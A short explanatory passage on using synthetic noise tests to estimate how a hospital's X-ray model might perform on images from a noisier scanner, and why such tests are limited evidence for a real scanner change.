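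Generic tests are more useful for changes that a hospital expects but cannot yet sample. For example, before buying a scanner that produces noisier images, a hospital could add similar noise to its existing X-rays and measure how much accuracy the model loses. A good result would support using the model on noisier images, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model will work with the new scanner, which might also change the contrast, the cropping or the markers at the edge of the image.
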